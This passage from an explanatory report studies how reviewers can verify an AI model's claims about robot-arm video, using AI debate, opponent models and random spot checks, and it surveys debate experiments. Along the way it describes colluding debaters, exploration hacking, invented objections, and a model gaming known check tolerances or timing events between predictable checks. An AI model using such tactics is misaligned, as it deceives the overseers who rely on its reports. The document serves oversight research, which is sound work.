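Their answer depends on the decision-maker and the informants. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition. For one who lacks these advantages, competition is not enough in general, but it can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and skepticism when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate a central condition more plainly, saying that at least one informant must want the truth known, whatever it is.

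This is the economic case for a zero-sum reward, which gives each side a reason to reveal the truth. If the arm entered the zone, the opponent gains by showing the entry, so the reviewer no longer has to treat every unseen segment as a possible entry. If the arm stayed out, the reporting model gains when the reviewer knows this, but it can't show 720 segments and has to rely on the opponent not citing an entry. The clip budget is a bigger problem for the success rate. When 54 grasps succeed, the reporting model gains if the reviewer knows about all of them, but five clips can't show that. Halving gives both sides a way to reveal the truth within the budget.

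### An opponent that misses the same events

How much the reviewer can learn from the opponent's silence depends on how well the opponent searches, and the earlier formula for a clip that a model fails to show applies here too. If the reviewer starts at even odds, silence should raise their confidence in "never" to 91% if the opponent would find an entry nine times in ten, but barely at all if the opponent searches poorly.

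Adding an opponent model may not improve the search. If both models look at the same 64 evenly spaced frames, they miss the same events, and the chance that neither sees any of the three entries stays at about 76%. If the opponent looks at 64 different segments, the chance falls to about 56%. Barnes and colleagues tell their judge to accept whatever both debaters agree on. This saves a lot of viewing, but any mistake the debaters share goes into the verdict unchecked.

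The opponent has an easier task than the reporting model because it already has the claims and can search the footage near the zone boundary for one kind of event.

Irving and colleagues want the two debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute, and they suggest using the same model for both roles. But two copies of a model are likely to overlook the same things. An opponent from another developer might overlook different things, though it could also be worse at searching video.

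Irving and colleagues also propose giving each debater access to the other's internal activity. They expect this to make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to prove to the judge. Such access could help an opponent find a zone entry that the reporting model detected but left out, but it would be little help in finding one that neither model detected.

### Collusion and withheld objections

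With zero-sum rewards, two models also have nothing to gain by agreeing to keep quiet, because whatever one wins the other loses. Irving and colleagues warn against changing the rewards to make the game less competitive. If both models earned more for appearing honest, they could support each other's lies.

A well-meant bonus might be enough to keep an opponent from disputing a selective citation. Suppose the winner gets one point and the loser loses one, but each model also gets three points if the exchange ends without a dispute, since that saves the reviewer time. An opponent that exposes the zone entries earns one point, while one that raises no dispute loses one and gains three, for a total of two.

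Zero-sum rewards remove the incentive, but they don't guarantee that a trained model behaves accordingly. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider models that avoid certain good counterarguments during training to keep people from learning about them. Training can't reinforce a move that a model never tries. Buhl and colleagues call this avoidance *exploration hacking* and say that researchers do not yet know how to rule it out reliably.

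One suggested check is to hold one debater fixed and train the other further against it. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that neither side was holding back much. If the retrained debater starts winning with zone entries it never cited before, it had earlier either missed or withheld them, but the result alone does not show which.

### Invented objections

An opponent rewarded for attacking reports has an incentive to attack true ones. The opponent can't fabricate footage, because the reviewer opens the original recording, but it can misdescribe a clip or make a harmless one look serious. The objection fails if the reviewer judges the clip correctly. However, some video models accepted false captions, as described earlier, which suggests that a model reviewer may sometimes misjudge the clip.

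Simple win-or-lose rewards make this worse. An opponent facing a true report loses one point whether it concedes or its objection fails, so inventing an objection can't lower its score. Irving and colleagues compare this to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which lowers the expected score but gives some chance of winning. They suggest that the judge could award a range of scores instead of only a win or a loss.

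For example, the opponent might lose 0.2 points for conceding and a full point for a failed objection, while still gaining a point for a successful one. If an invented objection fools the reviewer with probability $p$, its expected score is $2p - 1$, which is better than conceding only when $p$ is above 40%. The reporting model's score would be the negative of the opponent's, so the game would remain zero-sum.

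Some objections are true but do not damage the claim. If 54 of 60 grasps succeed, the opponent can still cite one of the six failures. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues use, the reporting model can concede an objection, which then becomes part of its argument, or challenge it and let the outcome of that challenge decide the debate. Here the reporting model would concede, since its claim already allows for six failures, and the reviewer would not need to open the clip.

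Even then, the models may influence what the reviewer learns beyond the correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that debaters who reach the right verdict can still do this by choosing which correct arguments to present and how to present them.

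## Experiments in which opponents choose what the judge sees

The closest experiment to a debate over video clips used still images. Irving and colleagues had two players argue about which handwritten digit an image showed, while the judge saw only a few of the image's pixels. The players could not alter pixels, so a liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to reveal. The reporting model can likewise mislead a reviewer by choosing which clips to show.

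### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

One player had to tell the truth and the other had to lie. The game went as follows:

1. Both players see the image and name a digit. The judge does not see the image.
2. They take turns revealing one pixel until the judge has six, or four in a harder version. They may only reveal pixels that are part of the writing, not the black background.
3. The judge decides which of the two named digits fits the revealed pixels better.

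Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a small neural network, on randomly chosen pixels and then left it unchanged. The players were search programs that tried thousands of continuations before each move and could consult the judge during the search. The liar won an image if any of the nine false digits beat the true one.

| Pixels shown | Judge is right, random pixels (%) | Honest player wins, liar can change its answer (%) | Honest player wins, liar commits to an answer (%) |
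|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

The last two columns differ only in whether the liar had to name its digit in advance. Without that rule, any wrong answer by the judge counted as a win for the liar, so the liar could steer the judge toward whichever false digit fit the pixels already shown. Requiring the liar to commit raised the honest player's win rate by 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and by 25.5 with four. A model that reports only that the session "went well" has the same freedom as the uncommitted liar, because if the opponent shows several failures, the model can reply that it meant a success rate of 60%.

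Moving second also helped the honest player. With six pixels and a liar that had to commit to an answer, the honest player won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. The gap was much wider when the liar did not have to commit, with the honest player winning 81.5% of the time moving second and 67.4% moving first.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this happened because the rules didn't let players reveal black pixels. A 5 resembles an 8 with part of the outline missing, so the way to refute "it is an 8" is to show a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. Similarly, if the rules of a video debate allowed models to cite only grasp attempts, the opponent could not show the arm standing idle to refute the reporting model's claim that it worked without a break.

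Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and can talk to the judge. Each may reveal only one pixel per debate, but can also state the color of other pixels without revealing them. If a statement is false, the other debater can reveal the pixel and win, so choosing not to reveal it amounts to admitting that the statement is true. In informal games, lying was extremely difficult as long as the players knew the game well. This supports the idea that two models can settle most objections without using up the clip budget, although Irving and colleagues did not count wins and losses.

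### A rerun with a fairer comparison

Beating random pixels does not show that the opponent helped, because a single player choosing all the pixels might also have beaten them. A 2026 rerun of the game tested this by adding consultancy, in which one agent names an answer and picks all the evidence.

The rerun divided each image into 36 cells, let the judge see four, and no longer assigned one player to be honest. The first agent named whatever answer it expected to win with, and the opponent tried to lower the judge's score for that answer. The main measure was how often the first agent's answer was true, since a user would receive that answer.

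The images were handwritten digits, items of clothing and small color photographs. Each set also had an altered version without simple statistical differences between the classes. In the first part of the rerun, the judge was again a network trained on random cells and then frozen.

| Images | True answers when agents pick cells at random (%) | Consultancy, full strength (%) | Debate, full strength (%) |
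|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| Digits, altered | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Clothing | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| Photographs | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

An agent in the first column of figures cannot choose its cells, but it can still answer with the class that the judge favors on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. That average is far more reliable than the judge's verdict on a single random set, which is right only 60.6% of the time for the unaltered digits.

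The rerun also tested agents of intermediate strength, which pick at random from their best few options instead of always taking the best one. In consultancy, the share of true answers fell almost steadily as the agent became better at choosing evidence, by 3.1 points for the unaltered digits and 22.8 points for the altered ones. The judge had learned from random cells and treated selected cells as if they were random too, so a strong consultant could find the rare sets that misled it. A reviewer makes the same mistake by calculating odds of 58 to 1 from five hand-picked successes as if they were a random sample.

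At full strength, debate produced 4.8 to 22.9 points more true answers than consultancy, depending on the images and on how the agents took turns. But it barely improved on random selection, leading the random agents by at most 2.9 points even when the rerun compared both protocols at their best strengths. The opponent mainly prevented the first agent from exploiting the judge.

Debate does less well when measured by the judge's own accuracy. With each protocol at its best strength, the judge recognized the image more often under consultancy than under debate on four of the six sets. In a debate, half the cells come from an agent trying to make the first answer look wrong, which is a large handicap when there are only four cells. A stronger opponent made the first agent's answers slightly more truthful but the judge less accurate.

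### When the judge learns how the evidence was chosen

The second part of the rerun trained a new judge for each protocol on the evidence that protocol produced. After each game, training moved the judge's answer toward the true one, so the judge could learn how much weight to give selected cells. Every protocol allowed a search of up to 1,296 options per image.

Debate's advantage disappeared when the judge saw both the cells and the first agent's answer. The answers about digits were then correct 94.4% of the time under consultancy and 94.1% under the best form of debate. For the altered clothing images, the figures were 75.5% and 76.2%. Debates in which the agents alternated one cell at a time did worse than those in which each chose two cells in a block, for unclear reasons.

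These judges had mostly learned to accept the first agent's answer. This did not destroy their accuracy, because training also taught them to penalize an answer when the cells showed it was false. The agent therefore usually did best by giving the true answer.

In some versions, the judge did not see the first agent's answer and had to identify the image from the cells alone. Knowing which agent had revealed each cell helped in these versions. In one form of debate, it raised accuracy on digits from 87.0% to 92.3%, compared with 95.8% for consultancy. It made little difference when the judge could see the answer.

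In one version of debate that failed, the opponent also had to name an answer, and the agents were rewarded according to how far the judge preferred one answer to the other. When the first agent named a strong answer, the opponent's best move was to name the same one. The difference was then always zero, so the choice of cells shown to the judge did not affect either agent's reward. The first agent's answers were still true about 94% of the time, but a judge that had to rely on the cells was right only 58% of the time. An opponent that endorses the robot-arm report before anyone has cited a clip would similarly have no reason to choose informative clips. The rerun avoids this problem by having the opponent name its answer only after all the evidence has been presented.

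These results weaken the usual reading of the 2018 experiment. The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% shows that an honest player can defend the truth with a few chosen pixels against a liar who also chooses pixels. But much of the advantage over random pixels may come simply from having someone choose the evidence, and some of the rest from a judge that did not account for that selection. The results do not affect the finding about commitment, because the rerun's first agent always had to name its answer in advance.

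Neither experiment settles the matter for video. In these images, the true answer is usually the easiest to support, which is why a single agent could be trained to tell the truth. With the robot arm, a single model can show the same clips whether the arm succeeds 40% or 90% of the time, so training the reviewer would not help. But an image rarely contains a cell that refutes a false answer, while each of the three zone entries refutes "never", so debate should do better on the zone claim than it did in the rerun.

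The agents also could not explain their evidence. In an additional test, they could attach a one-bit signal to each cell, but they mostly used the signals to repeat the first agent's answer, which the judge already knew, and accuracy hardly changed. Most other experiments on debate have used words, which can convey more than single bits.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Several of these experiments use *QuALITY*, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. A debater can quote a passage from the story, much as a model can cite a clip from a recording.

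The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for one of two answers, only one of which was correct. Each writer chose one to three short quotations to support their answer and earned a bonus when a judge picked it. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to decide and could look at the whole story. Some also saw the quotations, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments.

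Judges were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments, and least accurate when they had only the story. Quotations chosen by opposing sides therefore helped, but the arguments had no clear effect. Judges who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who said they did not, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to its place in the story. The equivalent for a recording would be opening a clip with the footage around it.

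The writers in that study did not respond to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals. It also used a more select group of judges, gave them up to five minutes and allowed them to abstain.

| What the judge saw | Incentive to abstain when unsure | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Abstained (%) |
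|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | Weak | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Story, quotations, arguments and rebuttals | Weak | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| Story and quotations | Strong | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| Story, quotations, arguments and rebuttals | Strong | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

The arguments and rebuttals did not significantly change accuracy under either incentive. However, every judge saw quotations from both sides, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding arguments to opposing evidence. It did not measure how much the opposing evidence helps judges, and a reviewer of clips depends mainly on that evidence.

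*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) obtained a better result with the same kind of question. Its judges saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted, and the exchange could go on longer. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. The statistical evidence for this difference was weaker than for some of the study's other findings, such as that debates between people finished sooner than consultancies.

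Judges' access to the source may explain much of the contrast. Judges who can skim a story may find the decisive passage themselves, so they need an opponent less. A reviewer who can watch only twelve of 720 segments is closer to the judges who could not read the story at all. Genuine quotations also matter, because without them a judge who cannot read the story would have to rely on each debater's account of it. Opening a clip in the original recording protects the reviewer in the same way.

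### Language models as debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, which could again quote from a story that the judge could not read. The researchers made the models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince the judge. This improved the models' skill more when they defended the correct answer than when they defended an incorrect one.

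*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that the judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but that in consultancy the judge became less accurate as the consultant improved. With a frozen judge, the image rerun later found a similar decline in how often a consultant's answers were true, but the truthfulness of debate's answers stayed about the same as the agents grew stronger.

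The comparison had a similar weakness, because the judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, and the consultant had to defend the incorrect answer as often as the correct one. A judge who believes the consultant 90% of the time, whether the answer is correct or not, is right in $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 50\%$ of cases, the same as guessing. Some of debate's advantage may therefore have come from the judge being too trusting when it heard only one side.

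In a follow-up, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained the judge so that its confidence matched how often it was right. They also trained a Llama model to debate and added more forms of consultancy. Debate was still the only method in which a stronger debater made the judge significantly more accurate.

That result is more favorable to debate than the image rerun's, although both studies trained the judge. The debaters in the text study could explain their quotations and attack each other's interpretations, which the agents in the image game could not. The text study tested whether accuracy rises as the debaters improve, while the image rerun compared how well the protocols perform once the judge has adapted to them.

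Debate's advantage also depends on the task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the comparison from hidden stories to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. In many of these tasks, the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less capable than they are. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes debate's gains over consultancy in this wider set as smaller than in the hidden-story experiments.

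*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) used a similar setup and varied the strength of both judges and debaters. Their strength affected the results on QuALITY, but performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed mostly flat as the strength of either varied. The study assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other and did not test whether advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

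The robot-arm reviewer lacks evidence more than skill, so the results from experiments that hid the story from the judge are more relevant. But even these may overstate how well debate would work for judging the success rate, because a few clips cannot establish a rate the way a few quotations may establish what a character intended.

### Sides that the models believe in

Most of these studies assigned the debaters their answers, which guarantees that a debater argues for the truth. In practice, an opponent model would have to decide for itself whether a report is wrong. Being assigned an answer may also affect how persuasive a model is.

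*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) first asked models for their views on subjective questions, then had them argue before a judge with a stated outlook. When the models could choose a side, they tended to argue for the one that suited the judge, even when their own view was different. In both debate and consultancy, they were more persuasive when defending what they believed. Judges also strongly favored the debater who spoke second, which is consistent with the honest player's results in the pixel game.

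If models argue better for what they believe, that would help an honest opponent, as long as its beliefs about the video are correct. But the study could not measure whether the judge became more accurate, because these questions had no right answers. In direct comparisons, arguments that went against a model's beliefs received higher ratings for quality, particularly for clarity and relevance, so a well-written argument is a poor sign that a model believes what it says.

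*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes another approach, tested on code and logic, in which one model proposes an answer and a second model agrees or disagrees and can give reasons. These roles resemble those of a reporting model and an opponent. This setup doesn't force the opponent to attack a true report, but the image rerun shows that agreement can also leave the judge with uninformative evidence.

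### Two models that see and a judge that cannot

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata tested debate about images with a judge that could read only text. They used four open vision models, each with about seven billion parameters, on three sets of questions that ranged from simple perception to college-level problems. Two models debated a question only when their answers differed, and each defended its own answer.

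Before deciding, the judge received a detailed description of the image from each debater and two rounds of arguments. It scored each statement for relevance, plausibility and level of detail, and checked whether the statement was consistent with the same debater's description. In the consultancy version, the judge heard from one model and could ask it questions. The table shows accuracy on the disputed questions only, so even the strongest model's own accuracy is low.

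| Vision model | Baseline: the model's own answers (%) | Consultancy (%) | Debate (%) | Debate's lead over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 | 12.8 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 0.6 |

Debate was the most accurate method for every model, but its lead over consultancy shrank from 12.8 points for the weakest model to 0.6 points for the strongest. The larger gains probably come partly from adding a better second answer. When Molmo-O debates a stronger model, the judge can choose the stronger model's answer, which isn't available when Molmo-O is the only consultant.

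Three of the four consultants also persuaded the judge much more often than they were right, while in debate a model's win rate rose roughly in line with its accuracy. Adhikari and Lapata call a model "deceptive" when it wins more often than it is right. The word describes the outcome and does not imply intent, since these models were defending their own answers.

Adhikari and Lapata also trained models on the reasoning behind the judge's verdicts, then tested them on questions left out of the training. The average accuracy of an older model, LLaVA-1.5, rose from 45.3% to 52.1% with reasoning from debates but fell to 43.4% with reasoning from consultancy. LLaVA-OneVision improved from 63.2% to 67.5% with debate and to 65.0% with consultancy.

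The judge in this experiment could not see the image. It could notice when a debater contradicted itself or left a gap in an argument, but not when a debater gave a false description and stuck to it. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model could mislead the judge with invented details, and suggest giving future judges partial access to the image. A text-only reviewer of the robot-arm recording would have the same problem, but a reviewer with a clip budget could open the disputed segment.

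Because the models debated only when they disagreed, the judge also never heard about errors that they shared.

### Debate systems for video

In recent work on video and image systems, "debate" often means a method of pooling answers in which several models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Each model's task is to answer correctly, and none has an incentive to hide evidence.

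In *AIM*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) built a system of this kind in which the models can send each other video clips. Each clip has a start time, an end time and a box around the relevant part of the picture. The researchers compared clips with written messages and with graphs that list the objects in a scene and their relationships. The results below are for *NextQA*, a set of questions about videos. Tokens are the units of text or video that a model processes, and their number roughly measures how much computation each method uses.

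| What the models exchange | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 72.4 | 39,814 |
| Graphs | 74.2 | 48,647 |
| Clips | 75.2 | 100,871 |
| Text and clips | 76.4 | 90,193 |
| Text, graphs and clips | 77.2 | 99,765 |

Adding clips to text raised accuracy by four points and more than doubled the cost. In a related test with still images, Fan and colleagues had the models send the coordinates of a region instead of the picture inside it, and accuracy dropped substantially. A reviewer likewise gains little from a pointer to a video segment without opening the segment.

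Before the exchange begins, one model in AIM also has to state the strongest reason its answer could be wrong and say what evidence is missing. A reporting model could face the same requirement. But AIM uses the reply to decide whether the models should exchange text, graphs, clips or some combination, and does not test whether the reply is honest.

*Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026) also pools answers, but about still images. Its judge looks at the image itself, treats the debate only as additional evidence, and must select one of the answers the models proposed. This judge is much better informed than a reviewer with a clip budget, but if every model had answered "never" to the question about the zone, the judge would have had to answer "never" too.

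A more adversarial design comes from Qi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *DVAR*, whose system decides whether a video is real or AI-generated:

1. One component examines sampled frames and lists anomalies, such as an object that moves in an unnatural way.
2. For each anomaly, one agent argues that a video generator caused it, while the other argues for a natural cause, such as wind or a camera effect. They challenge each other's explanations over several rounds.
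3. If an agent concedes or cannot answer an important challenge, the other wins that anomaly.
4. If neither wins, the system compresses both explanations into a standard form and compares their lengths in tokens, $\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{natural}} - \ell_{\text{generated}}$. A positive value favors the claim that the video is AI-generated, because the natural explanation needed more words.
5. A final component combines the results for all the anomalies into a verdict.

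The agents have fixed and opposite roles, so one of them usually has to defend a false explanation. This makes DVAR closer than AIM to the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed. But neither agent controls which anomalies enter the debate, because another component has already listed them. An agent can therefore misinterpret an anomaly but not conceal one. If the listing component misses an anomaly, neither the arguments nor the comparison of lengths will recover it.

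Other evidence suggests that an opponent would find it harder to locate counter-segments than to explain them. *LongVidSearch* (2026) tests agents that must search long videos for several connected pieces of evidence. When agents received the correct clips directly, they were nearly always accurate, reaching 100% in the best case. Almost all errors in the full task came from failing to find those clips. A reviewer who receives the right segments may therefore have little trouble interpreting them, at least when they are complete and nobody has chosen them to mislead.

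None of these video systems tests a reporting model that has found contradicting footage and leaves it out. A direct test would use recordings with known success rates and zone entries, and have a reporting model defend true claims about some of them and false claims about others. One group of reviewers would see twelve clips chosen by the reporting model, and another would see six chosen by the reporting model and six by an opponent. A third would see twelve clips drawn at random, since random evidence was so hard to beat in the image rerun. Model reviewers would first train on recordings with known answers, separately for each condition. The experimenters would have to count true reports rejected as well as false reports accepted, because an opponent could get every false report rejected by making reviewers reject everything.

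## Random spot checks of the uncited footage

In a *spot check*, the reviewer watches randomly drawn segments rather than segments a model selected. The reporting model can't influence the draw, so it can't exclude failures or zone entries. But most of the robot-arm recording shows neither a grasp attempt nor a zone entry, so most random clips reveal little.

### Commit first, then draw

A spot check has four steps:

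1. The reporting model submits its claims, defines terms such as "success", and can't change the report afterward.
2. The reviewer decides how many segments to watch and which results would lead them to reject each claim.
3. The reviewer draws that many segments at random from the footage the model did not cite.
4. The reviewer watches all of them and compares what they show with the claims.

The order matters because a model that had access to the draw could adapt its report to it. If the reviewer watches 20 clips, about 92% of possible draws contain none of the three zone entries. The model could report "never" for those draws and report an entry for the rest, and the reviewer would not catch it. A predictable rule, such as watching every 36th segment, has the same flaw. If the model also controls the arm, it could time the entries to fall between the checks.

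Without the second step, the reviewer might draw another sample after a dull result, or decide afterward that three failures out of ten are close enough to one.

### The chance of catching an omission

Let $N$ be the number of segments in the recording, $K$ the number that contradict the claim, and $n$ the number the reviewer watches. The first random segment misses every contradiction with probability $(N-K)/N$. The reviewer doesn't watch a segment twice, so the second misses with probability $(N-K-1)/(N-1)$, and so on. Multiplying these gives the chance that all $n$ miss, and the chance of catching at least one contradiction is

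$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{N-K-i}{N-i} = 1 - \binom{N-K}{n}\bigg/\binom{N}{n}.$$

For the zone claim, $N$ is 720, $K$ is 3 and $n$ is 20. It is easier here to ask whether all three entries fall among the 700 segments that the reviewer does not watch:

$$P = 1 - \frac{700\cdot 699\cdot 698}{720\cdot 719\cdot 718} \approx 8.1\%.$$

Leaving the twelve cited segments out of the draw raises this only to 8.2%. The next table shows how the result would change if the arm had entered the zone more or less often.

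| Segments with a zone entry | Chance with 12 clips | Chance with 20 clips | Clips needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 684 |
| 3 | 4.9% | 8.1% | 455 |
| 36 | 46% | 65% | 57 |
| 144 | 93% | 99% | 14 |

Watching 455 clips takes 76 minutes, or 63% of the recording. An opponent model that found one entry could settle the same claim with one ten-second clip.

A clean result is therefore only weak evidence that the arm never entered the zone. If the reviewer initially considers no entries and three entries equally likely, 20 clear clips raise their confidence in no entries from 50% to 52%. At the usual 95% confidence level, those clips rule out only that the arm was in the zone in 99 or more segments (at least 16.5 minutes of footage).

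The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every contradiction in the clips they watch. *Detecting seabird captures via video observation* describes a trial in which researchers attached known numbers of dummy birds to fishing lines and had people look for them in the footage. The main reviewer found 88.7%, and combining several reviews raised this to 94.3%. Spray on the lens hid some dummies. If a reviewer recognizes 88.7% of zone entries, the chance of catching one by checking 20 clips falls from 8.1% to 7.2%.

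Repeated checks are more likely to catch a model that omits footage habitually than one that does so once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of an organization's 20 controls each year and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault in one audit and a 68.6% chance over three. Similarly, if a model hides three zone entries in every two-hour recording it reports on, a reviewer who checks 20 clips per report will more likely than not find a hidden entry within nine reports, and has a 95% chance of finding one within 36. By then, someone may have relied on many false reports.

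### Ten random grasps

The same method works well for checking the success rate. A reviewer who draws ten of the 60 attempts at random should expect about four successes, rather than the nine implied by the report. The reviewer can estimate the rate from a random sample, unlike from clips the model chose, because every attempt has the same chance of being drawn.

If the reviewer decides in advance to reject the claim of "nine in ten" when at least four of the ten attempts fail, they will reject the false report 96% of the time. If the arm had succeeded in 54 of 60 attempts, they would reject the true report only 0.5% of the time. A stricter rule that allows at most two failures would reject 99.3% of false reports, but also 5.2% of true ones.

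Ten attempts are enough to refute a 90% success rate, but they give only a rough estimate of the true rate. Four successes out of ten would be unsurprising for an arm that succeeds 25% of the time or 60% of the time. The reviewer would need more attempts to estimate the rate accurately.

Spot checks thus suit contradictions that occur throughout a recording, such as 36 failures in 60 attempts, and fail on three segments in 720.

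### Spot checks on fishing boats

Fisheries already check reports against random samples of video. *Independent Validation of the Accuracy of Yelloweye Rockfish Catch Estimates* (Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk, 2009) describes a system that began in British Columbia in 2006. Cameras film all the fish as the crew hauls in the gear, and the skipper logs how many of each species came up in every fishing event. Within two weeks of unloading, reviewers watch a random 10% of the trip's events and compare their counts with the log.

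If the counts agree within a set tolerance, the log becomes the official record. If they don't, the vessel may have to pay for a review of all its footage and carry an observer on its next trip.

Stanley and colleagues used one year of these reviews, covering most of 1,274 trips, to estimate the total catch of yelloweye rockfish independently of the logs. They concluded that unreported discarding was negligible, because the official totals fell well within the estimate's 95% confidence limits, about 30% either side. Fishers who helped design the system had predicted this. They said it was already hard to record catches accurately enough to pass, so they would not risk misreporting even a few fish.

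A fisher who knows the system's tolerances could leave 5% of the fish out of the log, dump another 5% before unloading, and still pass each check. Likewise, a model with access to the reviewer's tolerance of three failures in ten could exaggerate just enough in its reports to pass most of the time.

Reviewers also could not watch some events because of poor light or water and slime on the lens. They drew replacements for these events, and 6% of trips had no review at all. Stanley and colleagues warn that the whole system would become suspect if fishers could make footage unreviewable. For the robot arm, the reviewer should record an unreadable segment as unresolved instead of quietly replacing it.

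Such checks are now widespread. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How to Review Electronic Monitoring Data While Safeguarding Privacy* (2020) lists the random logbook audit as the most common way to review fishing footage, and The Nature Conservancy's *Accurately estimating catch* (2025) recommends randomly reviewing at least 20% of fishing activity.

To catch rare events, regulators may need to review more than a sample of the footage. According to EM4Fish's *Australia's Perspectives on the Benefits of Electronic Monitoring*, Australia normally reviews 10% of each boat's fishing events, but in one fishery, all footage from areas important to Australian sea lions must be analyzed for encounters with protected species.

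### Drawing from more useful footage

A reviewer can find more contradictions with the same number of clips by sampling the parts of the recording where contradictions are likely. Each way of choosing those parts relies on information the reviewer must first obtain.

**Sampling attempts instead of seconds.** Twenty random segments contain fewer than two grasp attempts on average, so the reviewer would have to watch about 120 segments to see ten. With a list of all the attempts, the reviewer could draw ten directly. This works only if the list is complete. If the reporting model supplied the list, it could include the 24 successes and only three failures, and random draws would then appear to confirm a success rate of about nine in ten. A log of when the gripper closed would be safer. The reviewer could also check random unlisted segments for missing attempts. If the model had left out 33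 attempts, 20 of these draws would find at least one 63% of the time.

**Stratified sampling.** Here the reviewer divides the recording into parts, called *strata*, and draws from each. Stanley and colleagues did this by type of fishery. Suppose the arm makes 40 attempts on boxes and 20 on bags, and the reviewer watches five of each. They see three successes with boxes and none with bags. The estimated number of successes is

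$$\hat S = \sum_h N_h \bar y_h = 40\times 0.6 + 20\times 0 = 24,$$

where $N_h$ is the number of attempts in stratum $h$ and $\bar y_h$ is the success rate in its sample. That gives a rate of 40%. Simply pooling the ten clips would give 30%, because it would give too much weight to the bags. The method assumes that the reviewer knows how many attempts belong to each stratum.

Stratifying by time ensures that the reviewer samples every part of the session, but it hardly improves their chance of catching an entry into the zone. If they draw one segment from each of twelve ten-minute blocks, that chance is still about 5%. Stratifying by place helps much more. Suppose the arm works near the zone in only 60 segments, and all three entries are among them. A reviewer who draws only from those 60 has a 49% chance of catching at least one entry with 12 clips and a 71% chance with 20.

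**Drawing more clips where a simple detector flags movement.** The reviewer may not know when the arm was near the zone, but a simple program could flag segments with movement close to the boundary, and the reviewer could draw more clips from those. This depends on the program rarely missing an entry. If it flags 60 segments but misses one of the three entries, the chance that 20 clips include at least one entry falls from 71% to 56%. If it misses all three, none of the flagged segments will contain an entry, so the reviewer should save a few draws for the rest of the recording. Like an opponent model, the detector should not tend to miss the same things as the reporting model.

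Watching the footage around the cited clips works if contradictions tend to occur near the evidence for a claim. For example, if the arm tries again as soon as it drops an object, the segment before a cited success will often show a failure. The zone entries may have no such connection to the cited clips. If so, watching the segments on both sides of all twelve clips would catch an entry about 10% of the time, the same as watching 24 random uncited segments. A model that predicts this check could also cite successes with no contradicting footage on either side.

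### How large a penalty must be

A check that rarely catches a false report might still deter a model from making one if the penalty is high enough. Suppose the model gains $g$ if a false report passes and loses $P$ if the reviewer catches it, while an honest report earns nothing. If the reviewer catches false reports with probability $d$, the expected gain from a false report is $(1-d)g - dP$. This is negative when

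$$P > g\,\frac{1-d}{d}.$$

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses a condition of the same form, with extra terms for the resources needed to prepare each report. For the zone claim, $d$ is about 8%, so the penalty must exceed about 11 times the gain. For the claim about the success rate, ten random attempts give a 96% chance of detection, so a penalty of 5% of the gain would be enough.

A penalty of 11 times the gain would also punish honest oversights, so a model might refuse to make firm claims. That would be reasonable if it had looked at only a few frames, but a reviewer learns nothing from a model that never makes one. When Agarwal, Lin and colleagues trained a model to solve programming problems without also training an auditor, the model abstained almost every time.

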